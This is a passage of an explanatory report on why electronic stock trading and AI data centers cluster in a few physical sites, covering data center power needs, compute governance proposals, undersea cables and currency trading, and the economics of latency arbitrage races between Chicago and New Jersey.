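# Why Electronic Finance and AI Gather in Physical Places, and What That Means for Governing AI Compute

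## What does it mean for digital activity to concentrate in physical places?

A share order or a question to a chatbot can come from almost anywhere, but a machine in a particular building has to process it. In both stock trading and artificial intelligence (AI), much of that processing happens in a small number of buildings. The New York Stock Exchange keeps its matching engine, the computer that pairs buy and sell orders, in Mahwah, New Jersey, well away from its trading floor in Manhattan. The largest known AI data center is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which belongs to SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Its computing equipment can draw about 1,246 megawatts of electricity, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks such sites through satellite images and building permits.

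In the 1990s, many observers expected location to matter less as communication became electronic. Frances Cairncross, a journalist at The Economist, gave this expectation its best-known name in *The Death of Distance* (1997). The 2001 edition listed developments to watch, beginning with the prediction that "distance will no longer decide the cost of communicating electronically"; Laser Focus World's *The death of distance* (2001) reprinted part of the list. Cairncross also made the larger claim that location would stop being important to most business decisions, as Mike Mills reported in a Washington Post review, *Death of distance* (1998). Richard O'Brien's *Global Financial Integration* (1992), subtitled *The End of Geography*, had already applied a similar idea to finance.

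The claim about cost has held up well, since sending a message to another continent now costs practically nothing extra. But the claim about location doesn't follow from it, because a supplier that no longer has to be near its customers can move next to other suppliers, or next to a power plant. *The big picture* (1999), the economist Richard Layard's review of the book, pointed out that the telephone made the skyscraper practical, because firms no longer needed lifts full of messenger boys, though one might have expected it to scatter offices. Cairncross later conceded part of the point in Wendy Grossman's *A short history of the future* (2019), saying the book had missed the importance of closeness and the complexity of local supply chains. *Cables, Sharks and Servers* (Eichengreen, Lafarguette and Mehl, 2016) measured the effect in currency trading and found that undersea fiber cables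 helped to gather the trade in a few major centers.

### What a data center is, and what it needs

A data center is a building or group of buildings that houses computers and the equipment that keeps them running. Servers, the computers that do the processing, use about 60% of the electricity on average, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA) in *Energy demand from AI*. Storage and networking equipment use up to about 5% each. Cooling uses from 7% at an efficient site run by a large technology company to more than 30% at an inefficient one. Batteries and backup generators supply electricity during power cuts.

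Engineers measure the size of these sites in megawatts (MW) and gigawatts (GW, a thousand megawatts) because electricity limits how many chips a site can run. An average American household uses about 29 kilowatt-hours a day, according to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), or a steady 1.2 kilowatts. One megawatt would therefore supply roughly 800 homes, and one gigawatt roughly 800,000. Traditional data centers use 10 to 25 MW, according to the IEA. At full capacity, Colossus 2 would use as much electricity as a million homes, not counting its cooling.

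All these figures for AI sites are estimates, since owners rarely publish their own. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) reports that the true figure lies within a factor of 1.4 of the estimate about 80% of the time. The figures are for power capacity, and a site's average draw is typically 60% to 80% of that.

An AI data center needs chips, power, cooling, land and fiber, and most of these needs follow from the chips. Operators pack AI chips tightly together so that they can exchange data quickly. One standard Nvidia rack, or cabinet, holds 72 of them and uses more than 100 kilowatts, while a rack in an ordinary data center commonly uses about 10. Fans cannot remove the heat from such a dense rack. Instead, as Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* explains, a liquid coolant runs through metal plates fixed to the chips and passes the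 heat to water, and large machines outside the building release it into the air. These machines are hard to hide from satellites and help explain why the sites are so large. OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, covers about 3.5 square kilometers, but the computer buildings take up only a tenth of it, according to Epoch AI's measurements. Fiber-optic cable connects the campus to its users and to other data centers.

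Chips are also the largest cost. Epoch AI estimates that a typical 1 GW site in the United States costs about $8.5 billion a year, including the cost of equipment spread over its working life. Electricity accounts for roughly $0.6 billion of that, or 7%, under the model's assumptions about price and usage. A developer can therefore afford to pay much more for power, but can't easily find a gigawatt that is available soon. This is why the availability of power can determine where a site is built even when the price of power hardly matters.

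### What the machines do, and how much distance matters to it

AI uses these chips for training and inference. Training builds a model by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior, on large amounts of data. Inference runs the finished model, for example to answer a question. The usual unit for both is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. By Ostrovsky's figures, a recent training run for a leading model takes about 10^26 FLOP and a typical chatbot answer about 10^14, so one training run uses as much computation as a trillion answers. ChatGPT alone has around a billion users, who would together receive a trillion answers if each received a thousand. Companies also use many times more computation for experiments and abandoned models than for the final training run, so that run is a modest part of what a site does.

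AI compute here means the capacity of chips specialized for AI. It excludes any ordinary computing in the same building, as Epoch AI's data does. The common unit is the H100-equivalent, which is the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. Colossus 2 has nearly 1.5 million H100-equivalents.

Latency, the time a signal takes to get from one machine to another, matters much less for most uses of AI than for trading. A signal in glass fiber covers about 200,000 kilometers a second, so it takes 12.5 milliseconds to travel the roughly 2,500 kilometers from Texas to New York. Epoch AI compares this with the roughly ten seconds a model needs to write a thousand-word answer. The journey adds about a thousandth to the wait, and even a data center on the Moon would add only about two seconds. Self-driving cars and video games are exceptions, but for most uses of a language model, the user wouldn't notice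 if the data center were on another continent.

For a trading firm that wants to reach an out-of-date price before its rivals, 12.5 milliseconds is far too long. A signal in fiber travels 200 meters in a millionth of a second, so when such intervals decide races, even the length of the cable inside the building matters. Firms therefore rent space for their own servers in the same building as an exchange's matching engine, a practice called co-location. AI chips working on a single training run also need fast connections, but to one another, and that need does not tie them to Memphis in particular.

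### Place, owner and supplier

People who say that an industry is "concentrated" may mean that it occupies few sites, that few firms own it, or that it relies on few makers of some essential input. An industry can be concentrated in one of these ways but not the others, and different officials have power over each kind of concentration.

Concentration by place is the kind that can be seen on a map. The matching engines of the largest US stock exchanges are in three New Jersey towns: Mahwah, Carteret and Secaucus. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, 86 sites held an estimated 44% of the world's AI compute in September 2026. The count depends a little on how a site is defined. Epoch AI treats buildings as one data center if they share an owner or operator and are, as a rule of thumb, within ten kilometers of each other.

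Concentration by owner concerns who controls the machines, wherever they are. Three companies, Intercontinental Exchange, Nasdaq and Cboe, run most of the US stock exchanges. Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate the rental of computing power over the internet outside China. One owner can spread its machines over a hundred towns, and many owners can share one building, as in co-location, where the servers of rival trading firms sit a few meters apart. The owner may also not be the user. SpaceXAI owns Colossus 1, the predecessor of Colossus 2, but Epoch AI lists Anthropic, a competing AI company, as its user.

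Concentration by supplier occurs earlier in the supply chain, where equipment is made. Trading firms that compete on speed use field-programmable gate arrays, chips that an engineer can reconfigure for a single task, and two companies, AMD and Altera, sell most of them. The supply chain for AI is even more concentrated. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and the machines it needs to print their circuits with extreme ultraviolet light come only from the Dutch company ASML. A stage like this, which an activity must pass through and few parties control, is a chokepoint, regardless of where the data centers are.

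*AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) examines how much AI compute is on a country's territory and the nationalities of its owners and chip vendors. The host, owner and vendor are often from different countries. The paper's survey of nine large cloud providers found cloud sites with AI chips in 33 countries, as ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reported, but a foreign company can run such a site while a third country controls the export of its chips. These differences matter to governments because the host can refuse planning permission or a grid connection, the owner's government can put pressure on the owner, and only the supplier's government can stop the chips from being shipped.

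### Compute governance

Compute governance means overseeing AI by monitoring, allocating or restricting the chips and data centers it needs. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) make the fullest case for it in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They argue that compute is easier to govern than the data, algorithms and skilled people that AI developers also need, because it has four properties.

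A large AI system is detectable because it needs thousands of chips, a large building and a great deal of power. In early 2024, a paper described AI supercomputers that used "up to dozens of megawatts". The largest sites now use more than a thousand megawatts, which makes them even easier to detect. But satellite images show only a building and its cooling equipment, not which model the chips inside are training, or whether they are training one at all. A determined government might also hide a data center underground.

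Compute is also excludable, meaning its holder can keep others from using it. Whoever has the chip can unplug it, and while one person uses its capacity, nobody else can. A published algorithm or dataset is different because anyone can easily copy it. Sastry and colleagues give the example of the RSA encryption algorithm, an idea that the US government tried and failed to restrict in the 1970s.

Compute can also be measured. Inspectors can count chips, and each type has a known speed, memory and rate of data transfer. There is no comparable way to measure the talent of a research team.

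The last property is a concentrated supply chain. TSMC and ASML are the clearest cases, followed closely by Nvidia, which then had over 90% of the market for designing data center AI chips. Chips will always be physical objects that someone can see, withhold and count, but their supply chain may not stay concentrated. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari 2026) rests the case for compute governance on the other three properties and treats the concentration of chipmaking as a temporary opportunity that is shrinking. Sastry and colleagues also accept that this could change. If chipmaking spread out, the other three properties would weaken too, since a regulator can track chips from one factory much more easily than from fifty.

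A government could use these properties in three ways. One is to gain visibility into who has compute and what they are doing with it. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, required companies to notify the US government of training runs above 10^26 operations. They also had to report the location of any computing cluster that could perform more than 10^20 operations a second, equal to about 100,000 H100 chips. Colossus 2 has nearly fifteen times that capacity. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the European Union's AI Act still uses a similar training threshold of 10^25 operations.

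Governments also influence the allocation of compute. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and both the United States and Britain have funded computing for academic researchers.

The remaining use is enforcement, the ability to act when someone breaks a rule. A cloud company can cut off a customer today. Sastry and colleagues also discuss more ambitious ideas, such as chips with built-in limits on how many other chips they can connect to, or large training runs that cannot start until several parties agree. These are mostly proposals, and the paper's contributors disagree about which would be desirable.

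Sastry and colleagues acknowledge limits to compute governance. Training a leading model takes a huge cluster, but running one copy may take only a few dozen chips, so compute governance does little to control small-scale use once a model's parameters have been leaked or published. Some narrow systems with dangerous military or biological uses never need much compute. Algorithms also improve. BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit that runs courses on AI safety, cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability halves every eight months, so a threshold that covers the right models this year will miss equally capable ones in a few years. Strict control of compute could also cause harm by exposing private data or giving great power to whoever exercises that control.

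Is AI concentrating in a few places for the same reasons finance did, or for different reasons that could fade? While it remains concentrated, can governments use its chip factories, chips, data centers and power supplies to oversee it?

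## Why did electronic trading gather in a few places?

### From the floor to the data center

For most of their history, stock exchanges were rooms where brokers agreed on prices face to face. A firm that wanted to trade needed people in the room, and the businesses that served trading firms settled nearby. In 1924, the telegraph company Western Union was looking for a new headquarters close to both the New York exchanges and its own long-distance cables (Blum, *Mapping the Internet*, 2012). It built at 60 Hudson Street in lower Manhattan, and messenger boys ran from there to the trading firms. Some eighty years later, trading firms clustered around the same building because most transatlantic fiber cables ended there.

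Trading floors became unnecessary once computers could match buyers with sellers, and by 2020 they handled only a small share of trading. During the Covid pandemic, the New York Stock Exchange closed its floor for two months, Cboe closed its Chicago floor for three, and the London Metal Exchange shut the Ring, the last floor in Europe where dealers called out their bids. Trading continued, according to Markets Media's *Data-Center Strength* (2020), because the matching engines were running in the three New Jersey towns, in Aurora, Illinois, and in and around London.

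Safety and money were major reasons for the move to the suburbs. Many New York financial firms kept their computers in Manhattan or Brooklyn until the attacks of September 11, 2001, when regulators began urging them to move the machines out of reach of another attack. According to Data Center Frontier's *How Data Centers Power Wall Street and the Financial Sector*, this helped establish a market for large rented data centers in central New Jersey, and Superstorm Sandy drove more equipment out of lower Manhattan in 2012. After the 2008 financial crisis, many firms also stopped building their own data centers and rented space in shared ones to conserve cash. One of these is NY4 in Secaucus, which is owned by the data center company Equinix, is the size of five football fields, and houses the matching engines of several exchanges.

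### How nearness became a product

Safety explains why the computers left Manhattan, but fear of another attack would have been a reason to spread them out. Trading firms put their servers in the same building for speed. An exchange typically fills orders at the same price in the sequence they arrive, so when a price changes, the first firm to react gets the trade. Exchanges and their landlords sell faster access by renting out cabinets and power in the building, along with cross-connects, the cables that run directly from a customer's equipment to the exchange's.

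Customers who connect directly to the Texas Stock Exchange (TXSE), which opened in 2026, are buying a position near its matching engine. According to TXSE's *Member Readiness & Launch Guide*, only customers on the same Equinix campus can have a cross-connect. The matching engine is in one Secaucus building, and TXSE runs fiber of equal length to members there and in two neighboring buildings, so no member gains from having a closer cabinet. A firm elsewhere can lease a line from a telecom company, but its orders have farther to travel than those of members on the campus.

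An exchange can sell co-location in a building it doesn't own. CME Group, the largest US operator of markets in futures (contracts to buy or sell something later at a price fixed now), sold its Aurora data center to the data center company CyrusOne and leased part of it back. It kept selling co-location there, as WatersTechnology's *CME to Sell Chicago Co-Lo Datacenter* reported. Nasdaq's main data center, in Carteret, is an Equinix building, and in 2023 Nasdaq said it was expanding the co-location space for firms that wanted to be near its systems.

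According to figures from the research firm Dell'Oro Group reported by Markets Media, financial firms spent 1% to 3% more on rented data center space in the first half of 2020, despite the recession. Spending in some other industries fell by up to 10%. Bill Fenick of Interxion, which rents out such space, said the largest trading firms in London kept asking for more room and power.

### Why traders go where other traders are

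Co-location explains why a firm puts its server next to a particular matching engine, but not why so many orders go to that engine.

Economists call a market thick when it has many buyers and sellers. Suppose a pension fund wants to sell 100,000 shares. If there are only a few buyers, the fund has to keep lowering its price to sell all the shares, whereas with thousands of buyers it can sell them at close to the going price. The gap between the best buying price and the best selling price also tends to be narrower in a thick market, which makes every trade cheaper. So the fund sends its order to the biggest market, which makes that market slightly more attractive to the next trader.

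None of this requires speed. A fund manager in Sydney who trades once a week gains from a market in London with many buyers and sellers, however many milliseconds the order takes to get there. The cost of reaching London does matter. When it is high, a small local market can survive because its customers have no good alternative. Eichengreen and colleagues, whose study of undersea cables is the best evidence on this point, cite a 1998 model by the economist Thomas Gehrig in which falling costs of this kind strengthen established markets.

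In currency trading, for example, banks traded with one another mainly on two electronic platforms, EBS and Thomson Reuters. Dealers in dollars, euros, yen and Swiss francs mostly used EBS, while dealers in sterling, the Australian and Canadian dollars and emerging-market currencies mostly used Reuters. Both platforms had servers in Britain and the United States, so the split is better explained by dealers following other dealers than by speed.

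Market makers, the firms that continually offer both to buy and to sell, benefit when thick markets are close together. A market maker that has just bought shares on one exchange usually wants to offset the risk by selling similar shares, or a futures contract, on another. If the price moves before the second order arrives, it can lose money. According to PTG's *Recommendations for Matching Engine Migration to Cloud Infrastructure* (2026), a paper from a group that speaks for trading firms, the location of a matching engine "crucially defines" how a market maker can offset its positions. A new exchange therefore has a reason to open near its larger rivals. This may be why trading on the many US stock exchanges takes place in very few towns.

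### What undersea cables did to currency trading

The effect of better communication on financial centers is hard to measure because financial centers also attract better communication. Eichengreen and colleagues needed a change in communication that had nothing to do with finance, so they studied the undersea fiber cables that came into service from 1989 onward. Consortiums of telecom companies laid these cables to carry telephone calls and faxes, and later internet traffic. Countries got their first connection at different times, with France and the Netherlands connected in 1989 and South Africa in 2002.

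The trading data came from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which surveys currency markets every three years. The economists used seven surveys from 1995 to 2013, covering 55 currencies, including 12 that the euro later replaced. For each currency, they calculated the share of trading that happened offshore, meaning outside the country that issues it. The simple average of these shares rose from 20% to 60% over the period.

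As a further check, the study predicted each country's connection date from the length of its cable route over the seabed. Ridges and canyons make a route longer and more expensive, which affects when a country gets its cable but has no other obvious effect on its currency trading. Economists call a variable like this an instrument. The results were similar when the predicted dates replaced the real ones.

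In principle, a cable could push trading either way. It gives the sales desk of a local bank more prices, sooner, so the bank can offer its customers a better deal and keep their business at home. But it also makes London, New York and Tokyo easier to reach. Three things had been keeping trade at home: distance from those centers, a reasonably thick local market, and capital controls (government limits on moving money across borders). The cable weakened all of them. For distance alone, a simplified version of the model is:

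offshore share = βD + γC + φ(D × C) + other factors

Here D is the number of time zones between the country and the nearest of the three centers, and C is 1 if the country has a cable and 0 if it doesn't. The estimates for β and γ are negative, because distance keeps trade at home and a cable helps local desks. The estimate for φ is positive, because a cable makes distance matter less. Getting a cable therefore changes the offshore share by γ + φD, which is negative for countries within about one time zone of a center and positive for countries farther away.

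By this estimate, cables raised the offshore share of trading by an average of 21 percentage points across all the currencies. The share rose by about 50 points for the currency of New Zealand, which is three hours from Tokyo, but fell by 10 points for that of Canada, which is in New York's time zone. Each of the three barriers had roughly 80% less effect in countries with a cable than in those without one, though the evidence on capital controls is weak.

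The study also estimates that cables raised London's share of world currency trading by 10 percentage points, from roughly 32% to 42%, an increase of about a third. New York lost five points and the euro area's centers lost seven. These places were already large, but trading in dollars and euros makes up much of the market, and a good deal of it moved abroad. *Technology and the geography of the foreign exchange market* (Eichengreen, Lafarguette and colleagues, 2023), the journal version of the study, again puts London's gain at up to one-third.

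London's gain is less certain than the 21-point figure. The data show how much trading in each currency moved abroad, but not where it went. The economists assumed that each center's share of this trading matched its existing share of the market, so they assigned London, which had 42% of world trading, 42% of whatever moved.

The comparison between connected and unconnected countries is also weaker from the 2004 survey on, because every coastal country in the sample had a cable by then. The only countries without one were landlocked, such as Switzerland and Hungary, and fiber can reach those over land. Most of the useful contrast must therefore come from the first three surveys.

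Since 2004 the BIS has assigned each trade to the location of the sales desk that arranged it, and it doesn't record where the servers are. If a savings bank in Berlin asks Deutsche Bank's Frankfurt desk to buy yen, the trade counts as German even if Deutsche Bank's traders in London carry it out. London's large share therefore reflects where people and firms arrange trades, and it could have grown without any matching engines moving there.

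The data also end in 2013, before the first undersea cable built specifically for electronic trading, which its owners tested in 2015. The study offers little evidence about speed anyway. When the economists replaced time zones with physical distance, which determines latency, the effect disappeared. They conclude that cables mattered because they carried more information, not because they carried it faster. That fits the thick-market explanation and means trading could have concentrated in a few centers even if no firm had paid for co-location.

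### Texas exchanges and cloud agreements

Recent changes at the exchanges suggest that matching engines are firmly fixed in place. Several exchanges have moved to Texas, at least on paper. TXSE, which is headquartered in Dallas, completed its launch of trading on July 31, 2026, with more than 50 member firms, according to TXSE's *Texas Stock Exchange Celebrates Successful Launch of Trading* (2026). But its primary data center is in Secaucus, and only its backup is in Dallas.

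The established companies each moved the legal address of a smaller exchange to Texas. Intercontinental Exchange's *The New York Stock Exchange to Launch NYSE Texas* (2025) announced that the company would reincorporate its small Chicago exchange in Texas, rename it and open a Dallas office. The Real Deal (2025) reported that this exchange handled less than 0.5% of daily US share trading and that its owner said the move would not disrupt trading firms' access. Nasdaq reorganized one of its smaller exchanges under Texas law as Nasdaq Texas, according to a notice from the US securities regulator, the SEC.

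When Nasdaq agreed to use Amazon's cloud technology, Amazon supplied equipment to install in Nasdaq's own data center in Carteret, according to Finextra's *Nasdaq to migrate North American markets to Amazon Cloud*. A cloud company can run a customer's software in any of its data centers, so the agreement could have moved the trading machines elsewhere. Nasdaq moved one options exchange onto the new equipment in December 2022, then its bond exchange and a second options exchange in 2023. The second options exchange became up to 10% faster, according to a Nasdaq announcement that Markets Media republished as *Nasdaq Completes Migration of Third US Market to AWS* (2023). In the same announcement, Nasdaq still called Carteret the "center of gravity" for its US markets.

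CME came closer to leaving. In 2021 it signed a ten-year agreement with Google that covered its trading systems and included a $1 billion investment by Google, according to Bloomberg Law's *CME to Move Livestock Futures, Other Markets to Google Cloud* (2026). FX Markets' *High-frequency flap over CME’s Aurora data centre* reported that CME then considered closing the Aurora data center, and that Chicago trading firms whose networks led there fiercely opposed the idea. In June 2024 Google Cloud and CME announced that Google would build the new facility in Aurora (Google Cloud, 2024).

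In May 2026, CME still planned to move its livestock futures to Dallas from late 2026 until 2028, according to FX News Group's *CME issues updates regarding CME Globex Migration to Google Cloud*. It dropped the plan on October 12 because construction in Aurora was ahead of schedule (CME Group, 2026). Clients are due to start testing at the new Aurora site in mid-2027, and livestock futures should move there late that year. The other futures and options markets are to follow by the end of 2028, with Dallas as the backup.

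So CME's markets will probably stay in the same town, but they will depend on a different company. Trading firms will be able to rent Google's machines or bring their own, with equal latency, according to CME Group's *CME Globex on Google Cloud*. Firms that bring their own will still need a small virtual network inside Google's cloud. It is unclear how long they will have that option, since CME said in May that it was still evaluating it and would decide on a physical co-location site by the end of 2028.

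PTG objects to this kind of dependence and wants cloud access to be optional. It also warns that moving a matching engine to a new region could start a new race between cities. Its members have an interest in keeping the existing sites because they designed their systems around them, but that investment also gives an established exchange a reason to stay where it is. Newer exchanges without an established co-location business are freer to choose, and PTG notes that many have gone straight to the cloud because it is quick to set up.

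## How does latency arbitrage work, and what infrastructure does it pay for?

Trading gathered in a few centers largely because buyers and sellers wanted to be where the others were. Speed explains why trading firms also rent space beside an exchange's matching engine, and why they have paid for cables and radio towers that save a few thousandths of a second between Illinois and New Jersey. Much of the reward for being faster is latency arbitrage, the profit a firm makes by reaching an out-of-date price before anyone else does.

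### A race from Aurora to Carteret

In the best-studied race, traders compete to exploit price gaps between two ways of investing in the same companies. CME runs the market for the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 index of large US companies, in Aurora, Illinois. The New Jersey stock exchanges list SPY, a fund whose shares follow the same index. The two prices move together over an hour or even a minute, but not over a few milliseconds, because traders usually act on news in the larger futures market first. Kuhle (2022) notes in *On Market Design and Latency Arbitrage* that 89% of the price gaps studied by the economists Budish, Cramton and Shim began with a move in the futures price.

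The prices below come from *Information Transmission Between Financial Markets in Chicago and New York* (Laughlin, Aguirre and Grundfest, 2013), which covers trading from 2010 to 2012. An E-mini contract was then worth about $65,000 and a SPY share about $130. The smallest possible move in the E-mini price was $12.50 a contract, equivalent to 2.5 cents on a SPY share.

Suppose a market maker on Nasdaq, in Carteret, is offering 1,000 SPY shares at $130.00 while the best bid is $129.99. A large buyer in Aurora then pushes the futures price up by one step. The shares are now worth about $130.02, but the offer is still $130.00 because news of the change cannot reach Carteret for almost four milliseconds.

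When the new futures price arrives, several trading firms' programs at once send Nasdaq orders to buy at $130.00, with instructions to cancel whatever Nasdaq can't fill immediately. The market maker's program sends a message to cancel its offer. The matching engine handles these messages one at a time, in order of arrival. If a buy order comes first, its sender gets the shares for $20 less than they are worth, the market maker loses $20, and the other messages fail. If the cancellation comes first, all the buy orders fail. Either way, new quotes about two cents higher soon bring the New Jersey price into line with Chicago's.

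Traders call this sniping, and good equipment gives a market maker only limited protection against it. Budish (2023), in *The Case for Frequent Batch Auctions*, considers N firms with identical technology that learn of a price change at the same instant. One owns the old quote and tries to cancel it, while the other N − 1 try to trade against it. All their messages arrive together, but the matching engine has to put them in some order, and the owner's comes first only one time in N, so with five firms the owner loses four times out of five. No firm has private information, since the futures price is public. The profit exists only because the exchange processes messages one at a time.

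Laughlin and colleagues found evidence of these races in 558 days of trading records. They identified every millisecond in which the futures price rose, about 10,000 on a typical day, and measured how SPY quotes on Nasdaq changed in the 30 milliseconds before and after. They treated price falls the same way, with the directions reversed. On one ordinary day in February 2012, traders removed an average of about 400 shares offered for sale and added bids for about 400 shares during the seventh millisecond after a rise. Across the whole period, about 15% of all SPY trades were extra trades that followed a move in the futures price.

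Other races work the same way. Budish lists dozens of pairs whose prices should move together, including futures and funds for gold, natural gas and coffee. In a simpler case, the same share trades on many exchanges, so when its price changes in Carteret, traders race to reach the old quotes in Mahwah and Secaucus.

### How fast a price can travel

Aurora and Carteret are 1,179 kilometers apart in a straight line. Light in a vacuum covers about 299,800 kilometers a second, so no message can make the trip in less than 3.93 milliseconds.

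Light travels through glass fiber at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, and cables take detours. In August 2010, Spread Networks opened a fiber route between Chicago and New Jersey that was shorter than any before it, at a reported cost of $300 million. The route was 827 miles (about 1,331 kilometers) long. At 200,000 kilometers a second, light would cover that distance in 6.65 milliseconds, the time the company quoted. A straight cable from Aurora would still have needed 5.9 milliseconds, so most of the delay came from the speed of light in glass, which a shorter route could not change.

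Microwave radio sends the signal through air instead of glass, at almost the full speed of light. Dishes relay it from tower to tower along a path that can be nearly straight. The curve of the Earth limits the length of each hop. Halfway along a 70-kilometer hop, the ground bulges about 70 meters above the straight line between the two ends, so dishes on towers of ordinary height can't be much farther apart. A good network between the two markets therefore needs about 20 hops.

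| Route between the Chicago area and New Jersey | One-way time |
|---|---|
| Best fiber before August 2010 | 7.25–7.95 ms |
| Spread Networks fiber | 6.65 ms |
| Microwave networks licensed by 2012 | 4.2–5.2 ms |
| Best microwave network that Laughlin and colleagues expected | about 4.03 ms |
| Light in a vacuum, in a straight line | 3.93 ms |

The fiber times in the table start from a data center in Chicago, about 60 kilometers closer than Aurora, so they slightly understate the time from Aurora.

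Microwave operators in the United States must file the locations of their links with the Federal Communications Commission. Laughlin and colleagues used these filings to reconstruct 15 networks along the route, most of them registered to obscure companies with names such as Jefferson Microwave and Thought Transmissions. Jefferson Microwave used 20 hops and strayed only nine kilometers from the shortest path, while a rival used 77 hops and strayed 150. Every hop adds a small delay and more equipment to buy, so the fastest networks were among the cheapest to build. At $250,000 a hop, construction costs ranged from about $4.5 million to $20 million.

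Heavy rain can interrupt radio links, and all 15 networks together could carry only 3.4 gigabits a second, a tiny fraction of what one fiber route can carry. The low capacity hardly matters for latency arbitrage, since the message that starts a race is a few bits long.

Trading records show the shift from fiber to microwave. In mid-2010, the quickest reactions in New Jersey came seven to eight milliseconds after the futures price moved in Chicago. The delay fell to six to seven milliseconds that autumn, once Spread's cable was open, and to three to four milliseconds by August 2012. Some of the last apparent reactions came sooner than light could have made the trip, so either firms had learned to predict the futures price or they were sending orders to both places at times fixed in advance. Faster links therefore don't explain the whole decline, although its timing fits the dates of the microwave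 licenses.

The best microwave network would beat Spread's cable by about 2.6 milliseconds. The typical winning margin in a race, measured in London in 2015, was 5 to 10 microseconds (millionths of a second), so the microwave network's lead is about 260 to 520 times that margin. A firm that relied on the cable alone would hardly ever win, so the $300 million cable became obsolete for this purpose within about two years.

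Microwave towers can't be built across an ocean, so undersea routes relied on fiber for longer. A 7,800-kilometer cable linking Singapore and Tokyo cost about $430 million and saved three milliseconds. Hibernia, a cable company, planned to spend about $300 million on a New York–London route that would save about six. By 2021, trading firms were turning to dedicated satellite links between North America, Europe and Asia. Laughlin and colleagues also mentioned hollow-core fiber, in which light travels along an empty channel at close to its speed in a vacuum. A signal sent through hollow-core fiber along Spread's route would take about 4.4 milliseconds, which is nearly as fast as microwave, and rain wouldn't affect it.

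Firms also race over much shorter distances. The New Jersey exchanges are up to about 50 kilometers apart, which a signal takes 250 microseconds to cover by fiber. That is 25 to 50 times the typical winning margin. This is why firms buy rooftop antennas and wireless links between the exchange buildings, and why the sale of such links at Mahwah ended up in court. Inside an exchange's building, firms pay for co-location, specialized chips and the exchange's fastest data feed.

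### What the losers' messages showed

For years nobody could say how much latency arbitrage was worth, because ordinary exchange data record successful orders but not failed attempts. *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, likens this to seeing the winner of a race and none of the losers. Without a record of the losers, researchers can't tell a race from an ordinary trade.

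The exchange does, however, send the losers a failure notice over its network. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, studied these notices, which the Financial Conduct Authority, the British regulator, used its legal powers to request from the London Stock Exchange. The data contained about 2.2 billion messages from 43 trading days between August and October 2015, covering the 350 largest British shares. The time stamps came from the outer edge of the exchange's network, where a message leaves its sender's control.

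The economists counted a race when at least two participants tried to act on the same share, at the same price and on the same side of the market, and at least one succeeded and one failed. The messages also had to arrive so close together that the second sender could not have been responding to the first. This window was usually around 200 microseconds and never more than 500. The average share in the FTSE 100, the index of the biggest companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. If messages had arrived at random, a large company's share would have had only a few a day.

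For an average FTSE 100 share, races took up 0.043 seconds of the trading day but accounted for about 22% of trading volume. The most common gap between the winner and the first loser was 5 to 10 microseconds. In about 4% of races, the first message to reach the exchange lost because tiny random delays in the exchange's equipment let a later one overtake it.

Six firms accounted for 82% of race wins and 87% of losses. They made about 80% of the trades that hit someone else's quote during a race, but had posted only 42% of the quotes that were hit. Four of the six were mostly snipers, taking five times as much as they offered. Snipers beat the quote's owner in about nine races out of ten. So although many firms may keep servers in the building, only a handful really compete in these races.

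The average race was worth about £2, and in about a fifth of races the winner had a loss one second later. Spread over all trading outside the races, the profits came to 0.53 basis points (hundredths of a percent). That is about 50 cents on a household's $10,000 trade and more than $5,000 on a pension fund's $100 million trade. Investors paid just over 3 basis points in total to trade immediately, so Aquilina and colleagues calculated that ending the races would cut this cost by 17%.

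Latency arbitrage was worth about £60 million a year in Britain. Applying the London rate to share trading worldwide gave $4.8 billion for 2018, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion depending mostly on the time window used to define a race. The worldwide figure is much less certain than the British one because it assumes that London's rate holds in markets with different rules and geography. It also leaves out futures, currencies and bonds, which would raise it. But it implies about $2.8 billion for the three largest US exchange groups alone, whereas an analyst whom Laughlin and colleagues cite put the revenue of the entire high-frequency trading industry in 2012 at $1.8 billion. The years differ and estimates of that revenue vary widely, but the comparison is a reason to treat "$5 billion" as meaning only "billions". The data are also 11 years old.

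### Why firms keep spending

Firms build lines of radio dishes across Pennsylvania to win prizes of £2 because there are a great many of these prizes, and a firm that is even slightly too slow gets nothing. As Angel (2014) points out in *When Finance Meets Physics*, whoever comes second loses the trade, "whether by one minute, one second, or one nanosecond".

Only relative speed matters, so the spending has no natural end. If every firm in a race halved its reaction time, each would win about as often as before, despite having paid for new equipment. No firm can stop on its own, because it would lose nearly every race. Budish reports that the arms race hasn't eliminated the profits. Faster firms make each opportunity shorter, but new ones keep appearing whenever one price moves before another.

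A simple version of the model that Budish presents shows who pays. Call the total sniping prize in an hour P, and the income that market makers earn in an hour from ordinary investors R. A firm that posts quotes earns R but loses the prize to a sniper (N − 1) times out of N. A firm that snipes wins the prize one time in N. Firms are free to choose either role, so both must pay equally well:

R − P × (N − 1)/N = P/N, and therefore R = P

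Suppose five firms compete for a prize of $100 an hour. One of them, the market maker, loses $80 to the other four, the snipers, who make $20 each. To make the same $20, the market maker must earn $100 from investors, which it does by widening the gap between its buying and selling prices. New firms will keep joining the race until each firm's expected share of the prize, P/N, only just covers c, the cost of being fast. At that point P = N × c, so investors' extra costs, the prize and the industry's spending on speed are equal.

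Six firms would be unlikely to win over 80% of races if anyone could join, so they presumably keep some of the prize as profit. Still, spending and profits on the Chicago route are of the same order of magnitude, which fits the model. Laughlin and colleagues estimated that microwave networks would cost about $250 million to build and run for five years, which with Spread's cable brings the total above $500 million. They estimated the profit from racing to trade SPY alone at about $500 million over the 28 months they studied. That is probably too high, since they credited the racers with the full 2.5 cents on every share, and Budish, Cramton and Shim had estimated only about $75 million a year for the same trade. But the links also serve hundreds of other trades.

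### Do fast traders earn their keep?

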